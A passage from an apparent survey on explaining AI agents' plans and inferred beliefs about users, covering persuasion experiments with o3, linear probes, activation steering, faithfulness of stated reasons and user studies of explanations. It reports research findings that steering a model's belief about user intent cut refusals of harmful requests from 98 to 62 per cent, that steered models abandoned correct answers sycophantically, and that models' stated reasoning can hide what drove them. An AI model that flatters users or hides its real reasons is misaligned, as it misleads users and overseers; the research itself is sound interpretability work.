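When the target was the program, withholding the information from o3 cut its success from 65 to 6 per cent, which was no better than chance. o3 could have obtained the information by asking. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game, but it also disclosed 5.3 facts, including some that could lead the target to choose B. Human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts, and they did about as well without the information as with it.

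Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning with a theory of mind, which means using an understanding of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour to work out how to change those beliefs and desires. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have struggled to plan over several steps, keep track of information, or deal with a partner who volunteers nothing. They tested the version from April 2025, so the result may not hold for later models.

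o3 did much better at persuading people. It outperformed human persuaders in both experiments, though the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. Its success did not depend on finding out what its targets believed. In the hidden condition with assigned preferences, it asked only 0.4 questions per game, and Moore and colleagues calculate that the same messages would have persuaded the program in just 2 per cent of games. People may have volunteered information about themselves, or agreed to the persuader's choice when it cost them nothing. Those with their own preferences could also change their minds about what mattered.

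The results with people are less certain than those with the program. The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third because the target's initial choice didn't match the target's own preferences. The figure of 94 per cent comes from only 18 games.

In the hidden games, o3 often seems to have disclosed facts without forming a clear idea of what its target knew. An observer who watched it persuade someone could therefore be wrong to explain its messages by what it believed the person wanted. Bayesian theory of mind is open to this error because it assumes that an agent chooses its actions in light of its beliefs.

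### Reading the user from the activations

Removing text cannot show what a model has inferred from it. For that, researchers examine the activations, usually with a linear probe. This is a simple formula that estimates one attribute from the activations at a chosen point in the model:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. To train a probe for education, researchers collect conversations with users whose education they know, record the activations, and choose the weights so that the score separates the groups. They then test the probe on new conversations.

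TalkTuner, a dashboard from 2024, shows ordinary users the output of such probes. It works with Llama-2-Chat, an open language model from Meta, and estimates the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates appear next to the chat and change as it continues, and the user can correct them. Garg (2026) reports in *How High Is 0.6?* that the probes for these attributes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

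Participants in the dashboard's user study appreciated seeing the model's estimates. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that seeing them helped participants expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. Few similar tools for the general public seem to have followed. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed interfaces for inspecting and changing models' internals and found that most serve expert auditors.

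### When the words give the attribute away

The text of the conversations alone may explain much of the accuracy of TalkTuner's probes, which would make that accuracy weaker evidence that the model forms a picture of its user. Garg trained a simple classifier that looks only at short sequences in the conversation and doesn't use the language model. It was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, about as often as the probes. The separate probes that TalkTuner uses to change the model's picture of the user did slightly worse than the classifier.

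The conversations came from role play in which the simulated users wrote in ways that revealed the attribute, so their words largely gave it away. A probe could pick up traces of those words in the activations, whether or not the model had drawn any conclusion about the person. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user's attributes.

He suggests reading every probe's score against a floor, which is how well a simple description of the input predicts the attribute, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it:

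share of the headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For TalkTuner, the baseline score from wording alone is so close to the maximum that a probe can barely improve on it. Probes had more room to improve in a test of whether a model represents the truth of statements. Researchers trained them on comparisons between numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish. A text classifier trained the same way scored 0.49, no better than guessing, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with translations. The probes scored 0.97, closing 94 per cent of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score of 1. A convincing test of user models would similarly need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

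*Reading Between the Prompts*, a 2025 study of stereotypes, used cues that the researchers placed in the text. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on such cues work on ordinary conversations. They put explicit cues about the user before everyday requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) on similar texts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 there and 0.58 to 0.72 on the explicit cues. A probe that works almost perfectly when users state who they are may therefore miss most of what a model infers when they do not.

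Written profiles raise a similar problem. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines language models that recommend items from a written description of the user's tastes. Editing the description shifted the model's activations smoothly in a consistent direction. But a probe for the genre each user had reviewed most was right only 44.9 per cent of the time, while always guessing "romance" would have been right 53 per cent of the time. The activations mainly grouped profiles by their wording. An analyst who saw the activations shift after an edit could conclude that the model had registered the new text, but not that it represented the user accurately.

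### Changing what the model has inferred

A probe can correctly decode the user's age from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. For example, A's activations might encode that the user is over 60 while its choice of route depends only on the message about the ankle. "Because you are over 60" would then be a false explanation of that choice.

Steering tests whether the information matters. It is an intervention on the activations: the researcher adds a direction *d*, multiplied by a strength α, while the model is working, and leaves the text as it is:

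*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The steering direction usually comes from a probe or from the difference between the model's average activations on two groups of conversations, such as those where it infers that the user is rich and those where it infers that the user is poor. If steering towards "poor" makes the model recommend a cheaper trip, the income it infers can affect its recommendations.

TalkTuner's developers observed this effect on trips. A later forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, describes a similar test on arithmetic. The model gives the right answer, 18, and the user insists that the answer is 22. Llama-2-13b-chat almost always gave in when steered towards an educated user, and usually kept its answer when steered in the opposite direction. The sum and the objection were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the steering.

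Steering is cruder than changing a planner's *p*. Any large enough change to a model's activations can disturb its answers, so researchers also add random directions of the same size as a comparison. A direction may also change several attributes at once, and the best direction for reading an attribute may not be the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

Bajwa and Poesio studied this last problem in Llama-3.1-8B, looking at deception, sycophancy and the model's awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They compared two ways of finding a direction: training a classifier to separate examples with and without the behaviour, and subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. For deception and high stakes, the classifier was better at detecting the behaviour and the difference in averages was better at steering it. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The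 best place to steer the behaviour could also come well before the best place to detect it. If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still be using the attribute in a form that the probe did not capture.

They also measured whether steering changed the model's perception of the situation and whether it changed the model's behaviour, and found that the two measures could give opposite results. For example, a model steered to describe its user as poor may still recommend the same trip.

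### Learning to read and write the same belief

Holmov and colleagues designed a method that finds directions suitable for both purposes. Their target is what the model believes about its user, which may differ from the truth. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, varying the wording and the order of the answers. The probabilities it gives to the answers count as its beliefs.
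2. Take the model's activations at the end of the conversation, before any question, and compress them into a list of 128 numbers, the user vector.
3. Ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation, and add the user vector to its activations.
4. Adjust the compression and the way of adding the vector until the second copy's answers match the first's as closely as possible.

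The second copy gets no other information about the conversation, so the user vector must contain whatever it needs to give the same answers. Holmov and colleagues trained the method on three models with about 50,000 conversations, some from ordinary use and others written to get around a model's safety rules. They covered 13 attributes, including income, education, trust in AI and whether the user's intentions were good.

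To steer an attribute, they took the difference between the average user vectors of two groups and added it to the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78 per cent of the model's answers about the attribute, compared with 21 per cent for steering with the uncompressed activations and 13 per cent for random directions. The method also did better than steering with the uncompressed activations in the other two models, though by smaller margins.

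However, steering one attribute in Llama also changed an average of 37 per cent of the answers about the other twelve. So if a model recommended a cheaper trip after being steered towards a low income, the reason might be a change in the education or age group it assigned to the user. To name income as the cause, a researcher would have to check that the other attributes had stayed the same.

The most detailed test of behaviour concerns refusals. Llama refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests the researchers gave it. When they steered it towards believing that the user had good intentions, without changing the requests, the refusal rate fell to 62 per cent. Steering in random directions had a much weaker effect, as did steering its belief about the user's gender. The inferred intent therefore affected some refusals, while in other cases the request alone seems to have been enough.

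It is less clear that what changed was the model's belief about the user's intent. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly style were almost identical. Many of the conversations used as examples of malicious users also contained harmful requests. The intent direction may therefore partly encode how dangerous the request seems, which would affect refusals even without any belief about the user. The comparison with gender does not rule this out.

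The method also shows what a model assumes about a user when it has little information. The average user vector decodes as a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leanings, a neutral mood and good intentions, though the models were confident only about the intentions. This default probably partly reflects the training conversations. It plays the same role as B's assumption that most people can manage stairs.

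Holmov and colleagues also transferred beliefs from one model to another. They found a single rotation that aligned the two models' user vectors, and used it to copy a vector across when the models disagreed about a user. The second model adopted the first one's belief in 53 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. This resembles giving B the belief that A holds about the ankle, except that the researchers checked only whether the second model's answers about the user changed. Explaining why two language-model agents chose different plans would also require checking whether the plan changed.

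### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Asking the model why it chose the lift is much easier than probing it. A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the choice. To test for this, an analyst can change one item, check whether the choice changes, and then check whether the model had mentioned that item among its reasons.

An account can fail this test by leaving out something that mattered, as when a different e-mail address would have changed the answer but the account omits the address. It can also fail by citing something that made no difference, as when A says "because of your ankle" but would have recommended the lift to anyone. However, a cited reason can be real even if removing it alone changes nothing, as with the message and the appointment.

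Holmov and colleagues report a finding by Zhong and colleagues that models which treat recognised users differently rarely say so. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the answer because the model continues from it. Okcu and colleagues found that reasoning brought a model's actions closer to its decoded beliefs, but this doesn't mean that the written reasons are complete. Bajwa and Poesio motivate their work on probes with a 2025 finding that reasoning models' stated reasoning does not always match their internal reasoning.

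Asking a model directly about its user may also fail to reveal what it has inferred. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to answer questions about a model's user from the model's activations. The decoders outperformed asking the model itself, and they predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited its internals. To show why this matters, the paper gives the example of an assistant that infers its user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. Such an assistant might well not mention the inference if the user asked.

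### Asking for a number

A number looks more precise than a written reason, so one could ask A to rate from 0 to 9 how likely it is that the user can't manage stairs, and treat the rating as its *p*. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such ratings measure a model's internal state. They studied emotional states, using probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was.

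They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. After every reply, they asked the model to rate each of the four states from 0 to 9 in a separate question, and kept these questions out of the rest of the conversation so they could not affect it. They compared each rating with the probe's score for the same state, both during the reply before the question and at the start of the model's answer.

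The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose over the conversation while the probes' scores for them fell. Even where a rating and the earlier score were clearly related, the score explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings on average, while the score after the question explained 13.6 per cent.

The question had changed the state, shifting the probes' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their values at the start of the next reply in the original conversation. A question about the length of the previous reply, which didn't mention feelings, shifted them just as much.

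The ratings were not arbitrary, because steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32. A rating of happiness, for example, could be more closely related to the probe for interest. The models' self-ratings were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their third-person ratings of "the assistant". Larger models did not do better on the main measures, though the largest had only 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

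The probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than a separate inner state. Martorell and Bianchi answer that, even then, a rating that doesn't match the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure. They also did not let the models reason before answering, which might have changed the results.

Beliefs about users may be easier for a model to report than emotions. Holmov and colleagues derive their user vectors from activations that precede any question, yet the vectors predict the model's later answers about the user fairly well. However, they trained the vectors to reproduce these same answers, and they compared the readings only with random vectors, not with the text-only classifier that Garg recommends. Even if A reported a *p* of 0.9, it would be safer to remove the message about the ankle from the conversation and check whether A then sends the user up the stairs.

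## Putting a causal explanation into words, pictures and dialogue

Causal tests produce a list of beliefs, perhaps with scores, and model reconciliation produces a set of corrections to someone's planning model. To turn either into a usable explanation, a designer has to decide which items to keep, how to order and word them, and whether to present them as text, a picture or a conversation. An explanation that identifies the right causes can still fail if any of these choices is poor.

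### Choosing which causes to mention

A complete record of assistant A's reasoning would run roughly as follows: the user wrote that they had sprained an ankle; so they have a sprained ankle; people with sprained ankles usually can't manage stairs; so the probability of trouble is 0.9; the stairs would take 37 minutes on average; the lift takes 14; 14 is less than 37. All seven steps contributed to the choice, but few users would want to read them all.

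Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested which kinds of step people can do without. Their system starts from the record of a logical reasoning program that detects events such as illegal fishing, and shortens it with up to three rules:

- Flatten Logic removes restatements ("we were told X, so X") and steps that only join facts together. In A's record, it would remove the second step.
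- Flatten Rules removes the general rules that connect facts with conclusions, such as the one about sprained ankles and stairs.
- Filter Knowledge removes background knowledge, such as how long the lift takes.

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people online and analysed the ratings from 111 of them. Each participant saw six pairs of explanations of events such as fog or suspicious activity at sea, and rated both versions for how understandable, detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy they were. Participants generally preferred the longer version, but leaving in the restatements made no significant difference to the ratings, and 65 per cent of those who compared versions with and without them found no helpful information in the extra text.

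Most participants who commented on the general rules found them helpful because they showed how the facts fitted together. One participant called an explanation without them "disjointed". The value of background knowledge depended on the case. Participants didn't need the reminder that 35 degrees is more than 25, but one found that knowing the humidity levels helped them understand a prediction of thunderstorm asthma. Five people with a defence background gave broadly similar ratings. One of them valued the definition of "illegal fishing activities", which can be met without any fish.

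The general rules appeared as footnotes, which readers could skip, so people might like them less in the main text. Participants also only rated the explanations and did not have to use them.

The results suggest that A should leave out the restatement and the arithmetic, but should say how the cause led to the choice unless the listener can work that out. Most people can do so for a sprained ankle, but if the message had mentioned an ear infection, A would have to add that ear infections can affect balance.

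A system with a model of its listener can decide this case by case. Like Halpern and Pearl, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) represents the listener by the possibilities he or she has not ruled out, but it also gives each one a probability. An answer *m* makes the remaining possibilities more probable:

P(w | m) = P(w) / P(m), for every possibility w in which m is true

Suppose a friend is certain that the lift works but sees only a 10 per cent chance that the user has sprained an ankle. Telling the friend that the lift works changes neither probability, so A can leave it out. Mentioning the sprain raises its probability from 10 per cent to 100. If A is wrong and the friend thinks the lift is broken, the shorter explanation will fail.

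### Putting the reasons in order

Model reconciliation defines an explanation as an unordered set of corrections. But a listener takes in corrections one at a time, and their order affects how the plan looks to them after each one.

If Fetch has to explain all three facts about its arm and torso, for example, it should start with the arm rule and end with the torso rule, so that its plan looks as good as possible after each step. The order hardly matters in a written paragraph, but it matters in a conversation because the person may interrupt halfway.

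### Words and numbers for probabilities

The simplest way to put the selected reasons into words is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps, such as "I chose [plan] rather than [alternative] because [belief]." A template can't introduce a reason that the method did not supply, but it becomes clumsy when there are several reasons. The designer also has to decide how to fill the gaps, such as whether to print a probability as a number or a word.

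People interpret probability words differently. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50 per cent and another at least 75 per cent. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, which pools results from medical studies, reports that people on average took "very likely" to mean 84 per cent and "rare" to mean 10 per cent, with wide variation around both. European guidelines on scientific advice, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, add that people tend to read high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher. Giving readers a table converting the words into numbers helped only slightly.

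A designer can also put the range next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of doing this with 924 people, using guidelines from the US intelligence services in which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. That range would be too wide for the station example, where the lift becomes the better choice at about 13 per cent. An assistant that puts the risk at 8 per cent would choose the stairs and one that puts it at 18 per cent would choose the lift, yet both could truthfully call the risk "very unlikely". A word is enough to explain A's choice because A's 90 per cent is far above the threshold, but an explanation needs a number when the estimate is close to the threshold.

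Language models add another source of variation if they choose or interpret the words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions of probability into numbers, and compared the results with averages from studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but read "possible" as about 51 per cent on average, compared with 37 per cent for people. Petridis and colleagues also had each model put a number into words and then convert those words back into a number. For a few models, the final number was no closer to the original than chance would produce. If A passes its belief to another assistant, it should therefore pass on the number.

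Numbers are more precise, but the listener has to know what they measure. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight chatbot users designs with labels such as "85% confidence". Some took this as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations during the interview, and one assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer.

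Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw sources, and some saw neither. These additions slightly affected what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

A confidence figure is even less suitable for a plan than for an answer. Suppose an assistant estimates a 20 per cent chance of trouble on the stairs, which would delay the user by half an hour. It will choose the lift, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that the stairs would be quicker. If it said it was "20 per cent confident" in the lift, the user would reasonably ignore its advice. It would be better to state the risk and the delay: "There's a one-in-five chance that you can't manage the stairs, and that would delay you by half an hour."

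### Keeping to words the listener knows

An explanation can also contain terms the listener doesn't know. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) removes such terms by knowledge forgetting, an operation that shortens a set of formulas without losing the conclusion. The method needs a list of the terms the listener knows, but it can work with little or no information about what the listener believes.

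Their worked example has four formulas, which one can read in terms of the station:

1. The lift works.
2. The user has a sprained ankle.
3. A user with a sprained ankle has a step-free profile.
4. If the lift works and the user has a step-free profile, the lift is the best route.

Suppose the user has never heard of a "step-free profile", a label inside the program. The method forgets this term by combining formulas 3 and 4 into one: if the lift works and the user has a sprained ankle, the lift is the best route. The explanation now has three formulas, all in familiar terms, and the conclusion still follows.

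In general, forgetting a term λ from a knowledge base KB gives

F(KB, λ) = KB↓λ ∪ Res(KB↑λ, λ)

KB↓λ contains the formulas that do not mention λ, and KB↑λ contains those that do. Res combines each formula containing λ with each one containing its negation, so that λ cancels out. Any conclusion that followed from the original formulas and doesn't mention λ also follows from the new ones. Unlike Flatten Rules, forgetting replaces the rules it removes with a shorter one, so it keeps the connection that Blom and colleagues' participants missed.

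The algorithm takes the explanations that model reconciliation produces and tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms until one explanation has few enough formulas. It never forgets terms the person knows or terms in the statement it has to explain. Because the limit applies only to the number of formulas, an explanation that already meets it can keep a term the person doesn't know.

Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the algorithm on four standard planning domains. With the limit at 80 per cent of the original length, the longest explanation shrank from 85 formulas to 68, though the limit largely determines this result. The run times are more informative, since finding the original explanation took nearly all the time and the forgetting step added little.

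In a study, the researchers also asked 120 people to make sense of why a robot had sent data to its base. They replaced some terms in the explanation with Greek letters and told participants what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half the participants received a version that used only the terms they knew, and the rest received the full explanation.

| Average rating out of 5 | One term known: adapted / full | Two terms known: adapted / full | Three terms known: adapted / full |
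|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the decision | 3.90 / 2.65 | 4.45 / 2.60 | 3.60 / 2.70 |
| I could explain it to someone else | 3.95 / 2.10 | 4.05 / 2.30 | 3.35 / 2.75 |

With one or two known terms, the adapted version scored significantly higher on all seven questions. With three known terms, it scored significantly higher on only three questions, and the one in the second row was not among them. The comparison favored the adapted version, since hardly anyone would prefer an explanation containing meaningless letters. Real jargon is often partly understandable, so the benefit of removing it may be smaller. Participants also judged their own understanding, which nobody tested.

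### Showing plans as pictures

Pictures can show how the parts of a plan depend on one another, which is hard to follow in a list of corrections. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022), in *VizXP*, present an interface with two linked views:

- The first view shows the actions in order, with each action's conditions entering at the top and its effects leaving at the bottom. Colours mark the conditions that are wrong, missing or satisfied.
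- The second is a map of the situation at any chosen step, with icons for objects such as trucks and packages.

The first view suits mistakes about how actions work, and the second suits mistakes about the starting situation or the goal. Kumar and colleagues also suggest showing the agent's plan next to the person's. If the person has only part of an alternative plan in mind, the interface could show just the steps where the plans differ.

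In a test of the interface, 200 people were asked to plan the delivery of a package by truck and plane. The instructions contained a deliberate mistake, either about where planes can fly or about where the package was. Participants then received a correction, answered seven questions about it and revised their plans. The analysis covers the 170 who had made a valid plan from the faulty instructions and passed the attention checks.

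| | Pictures and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 83 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Corrected their plan | 70.1% | 62.7% |

Only the difference in correct answers was statistically significant. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly but still failed to correct their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors, though some of these people may have understood the correction without being able to plan with it. The group with pictures had used them while making their first plan, so part of their advantage may come from that practice.

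VizXP displays conditions that are either satisfied or not. It could show that a plan using the stairs requires a user who can climb them, but it has no obvious way to show that A and B assign different probabilities to this condition.

### Talking about a plan

In a conversation, people can ask what they want to know, so the designer of the explanation doesn't have to anticipate their questions as with a text or picture. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to mediate between a person and planning software when the person has more goals than any plan can achieve. For instance, a parent might want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time.

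The planning software computes two things. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan can achieve any smaller part of the set. Here, dinner and the match are a conflict. A correction is a smallest set of goals that the user could drop to make the rest possible, in this case either dinner or the match. The language model handles the wording at both ends:

1. The user types a question or picks one that the language model suggests, such as "How can I find time to cook dinner?"
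2. A copy of the language model assigns the question to one of six types and matches "cook dinner" to a goal on the planner's list.
3. The planning software finds the conflicts and corrections that answer this type of question.
4. Another copy of the language model selects from them and words the reply: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The interface also shows how the system interpreted the question, so the user can spot a mistake. For follow-up questions, step 4 can reuse the earlier results without running the planning software again.

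Fouilhé and colleagues compared this system with a version that offered fixed questions and answered them with templates. All 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day by choosing from 19 goals, each worth one to three points. The task had 224 conflicts. Neither the planner nor the language model received the goals' point values.

| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
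| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores were nearly the same. People with the language model asked half as many questions, but one question could cover several goals, so they triggered an average of 41.7 queries to the planning software. They also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

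In the group with the language model, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (*r* = 0.33). The template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that active users benefit from conversation, but more motivated people may have both asked more questions and planned better.

The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the system had classified 91 correctly. In some of the other cases, it treated a new question as a follow-up and did not run the planning software. This error is more serious than an awkward sentence because the language model can write a fluent answer from another question's results. Nobody measured how accurately the language model summarised the results in step 4, where it selects which of hundreds of conflicts to tell the user about.

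The same division of labour would suit explanations that cite beliefs. The planner would run the exchange test, and the language model would put the result into words.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose the user asks A, "Why did you choose the lift route when the other assistant chose the stairs?" The planner has run the exchange test, so A knows that only the belief about the user matters.

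A can answer in one sentence: "I read your message about your sprained ankle, but the other assistant hadn't, so it assumed you could manage the stairs." This gives the difference in information and B's assumption, which is all many users need, but it leaves out how certain A is and how much would be at stake if A were wrong. It also makes a claim about B, which A can support only if it has access to B's record.

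A comparison of the two plans shows what is at stake:

| | Lift | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| If you can manage stairs | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| If you can't | 14 minutes | 40 minutes |

The user can see that A is risking four minutes to avoid losing 26, and can choose a route without knowing anything about probabilities. But A and B would agree on every number in the table, so the table does not explain why they chose differently.

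A table of beliefs does explain that:

| | This assistant | The other assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read your message about your ankle | yes | no |
| Chance that you can't manage stairs | 90% | 5% |
| Average time by the stairs | 37 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Time by the lift | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |

This shows where the two assistants disagree and that they agree about the lift. It suits a developer better than someone hurrying to a train. Readers could mistake the 90 per cent for a measurement, but it is A's estimate from a single message. The averages may also confuse people, since a journey by the stairs would take either 10 or 40 minutes, not 37.

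In a dialogue, A could begin with the one-sentence answer. The user then asks how sure A is that the stairs would be a problem. "About 90 per cent," A replies. "I'd send you up the stairs if I thought the risk was below 13 per cent." The user says that the ankle has healed, and A answers, "Then take the stairs. You'll save four minutes."

The dialogue is the only one of the four that ends with a better plan. It gives the user each detail only when they ask for it, so someone who never asks about the risk will not learn that A would have chosen the lift on much weaker evidence. A also has to compute the 13 per cent, because a language model could produce an equally convincing number without computing it.

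### Disclosing and correcting beliefs about the user

Three of these answers mention the user's ankle. The user may be glad to learn that A read the message, but if the phone reads the answer aloud on a crowded platform, people nearby will hear about the injury too. Knowledge forgetting can also remove this medical detail. Forgetting "sprained ankle" instead of "step-free profile" leaves two reasons, that the lift works and that the user has a step-free profile, and the choice still follows from them. However, if the profile is wrong, the user can no longer tell which piece of evidence to correct.

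An explanation can also reveal something the system inferred about the user that the user never said. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions that remember their users, one participant objected when the companion inferred that they wanted a listener rather than advice because they often confided in it. Another complained that the companion classed them as "introverted" in every situation, though they added that correcting it could help. A third didn't want the companion to remember a passing mood for more than a week.

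*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends separating what the user said from what the system concluded, and showing the date and source conversation for each entry. For A, the user's statement would be "You wrote on Monday that you had sprained your ankle", and the system's conclusion would be "You probably can't manage stairs." A user with a well-strapped ankle could then confirm the statement and reject the conclusion. The paper also recommends letting users limit what the system may use a piece of information for, and mark an event as over, such as when the ankle has healed.

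A system can also check a belief with the user before storing it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) suggests keeping new memories "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects them, and treating the system's inferences as hypotheses for the user to confirm. But perfect information about the stairs would save A only 24 seconds on average, so a question that takes longer than that to answer isn't worth asking for this journey alone. It may be worth asking if A will plan many more journeys with the same belief.

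*What should AI forget?* (2026) objects that correcting a system's memory after the fact leaves users to notice what it should not have kept and fix the entries one at a time. It proposes keeping some kinds of information out of memory by default. This would spare users some unwelcome explanations, but it could also exclude useful information. If the rule excluded injuries, A would forget about the ankle after this conversation and might send the user up the stairs the next day.

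Users also need to be able to find the controls. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators stop developers from burying them in a settings menu. It also warns that attackers could extract private information from an agent's memory. This risk remains even if the agent never mentions the information in an explanation.

A correction has to change the plan as well as the entry on the screen. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that users will find a system fairer and trust it more if their corrections quickly and visibly affect its behaviour, but does not test this. So when the user rejects the entry about stairs, A should replan and show the new route. With a language-model agent, this may also require removing the old message from the conversation. If the model has inferred something that no entry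 records, the user would need a tool such as the TalkTuner dashboard to correct it.

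## What user studies have found

Researchers have tested only some of these methods on people, and the tests measure different things. Researchers can ask participants to predict what an agent will do next, or give them a task that depends on understanding its plan. They can also ask participants which explanation they prefer, how much they trust the agent, or how well they think they understand it. Opinions are easier to collect than predictions or task results, but they can lead to different conclusions. In a few studies, people write explanations so that researchers can see what automatically generated ones should look like.

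### How people explain plans themselves

In model reconciliation, explaining a plan means correcting the listener's picture of the task. In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues examined whether people would produce the kinds of explanation this approach defines. Each participant played a robot inside a damaged building. For each of 12 plans, they saw an accurate map with the robot's plan next to the out-of-date map of a teammate outside, and marked changes on the teammate's map until the plan would look workable and better than any other.

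Twelve people received only these instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the two maps. The researchers asked another ten to use as little information as possible, and this group mostly gave minimally complete explanations, the smallest sets of corrections that make the plan the best one. Plan patches, which may not rule out a better plan, were rare in both groups.

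People can therefore pick out the corrections that matter, but these participants mostly did so only when asked. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected the first group to be brief too, and suggest that it gave full lists because they were short enough and there was no time pressure.

The study can't show that people naturally explain plans by correcting someone's model, because participants were instructed to do so. Most agreed that map updates were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient, although the paper's summary describes them as both. Many participants also wrote extra notes, which are more revealing because they were unprompted. Some compared the plan's cost with that of a particular route the teammate might have in mind. Others left out corrections that the teammate could work out by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive down a corridor will realise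 that no rubble blocks it.

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues let participants explain in whatever form they chose. They gave 20 people four planning tasks and the best plan for each. Participants then imagined a constraint that ruled out this plan, and explained why the new plan took longer or why no plan was possible. In one task, a driver has to deliver meat and cereals. If the truck is unrefrigerated, the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so the driver has to visit the butcher first, which makes the trip longer.

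The study used two constraints per task and produced 160 explanations. Two coders classed 123 as causal, meaning the explanation gave a reason for the difference. The other 37 only described the difference, for example by pointing out that the new plan had more steps. The coders initially agreed on 89 per cent of the explanations.

To check whether a cited detail mattered, the researchers removed it from the task and planned again, both with and without the constraint. They call this removal an abstraction. It has two measures:

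convergence = 1 − (difference in cost after removing the detail / original difference in cost)

perturbation = change in the cost of the best unconstrained plan / its original cost

In the station example, assistant A's lift route takes 14 minutes, and requiring the stairs raises this to 37. Without the delay for a user who can't manage stairs, both plans take 10 minutes. Convergence is therefore 1, meaning the delay explains the whole difference. But perturbation is 4/14, or about 0.29, because A's best plan has changed too.

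| Effect of removing the detail | Times participants cited such a detail |
|---|---|
| Closes the gap, and the unconstrained plan costs the same | 127 |
| Closes the gap, but the unconstrained plan becomes cheaper | 32 |
| Narrows the gap | 58 |
| Leaves the gap as it was | 48 |

Krarup and colleagues found that 151 of the 160 explanations (94 per cent) cited at least one detail that the researchers could remove, and they conclude that people rely heavily on abstraction. But nearly any answer that mentions a feature of the task will meet this criterion, including purely descriptive ones.

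Participants' mistakes in explaining plans are useful to a designer. Participants cited irrelevant details 48 times, 27 of them in answer to a single question about a satellite that has to use a second imaging instrument. Most of those 27 times, they blamed the time needed to switch the instrument on and off and calibrate it, but the satellite could do this while it was busy with something else. A program trained to imitate human explanations could learn the same error. Removing the detail and planning again would expose it.

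The researchers also expected each explanation to cite a single detail, but only 71 of the 151 did, and the rest cited between two and five. This result doesn't support the researchers' recommendation to keep automatic explanations minimal, though it may still be good advice.

These participants knew all the facts and were not explaining them to anyone in particular, so the study doesn't show what people would tell a listener who holds a false belief. The ranking experiment by Ying and colleagues comes closer because it tested which of a player's beliefs people would mention, but its participants chose among ready-made statements.

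### What listeners can do afterwards

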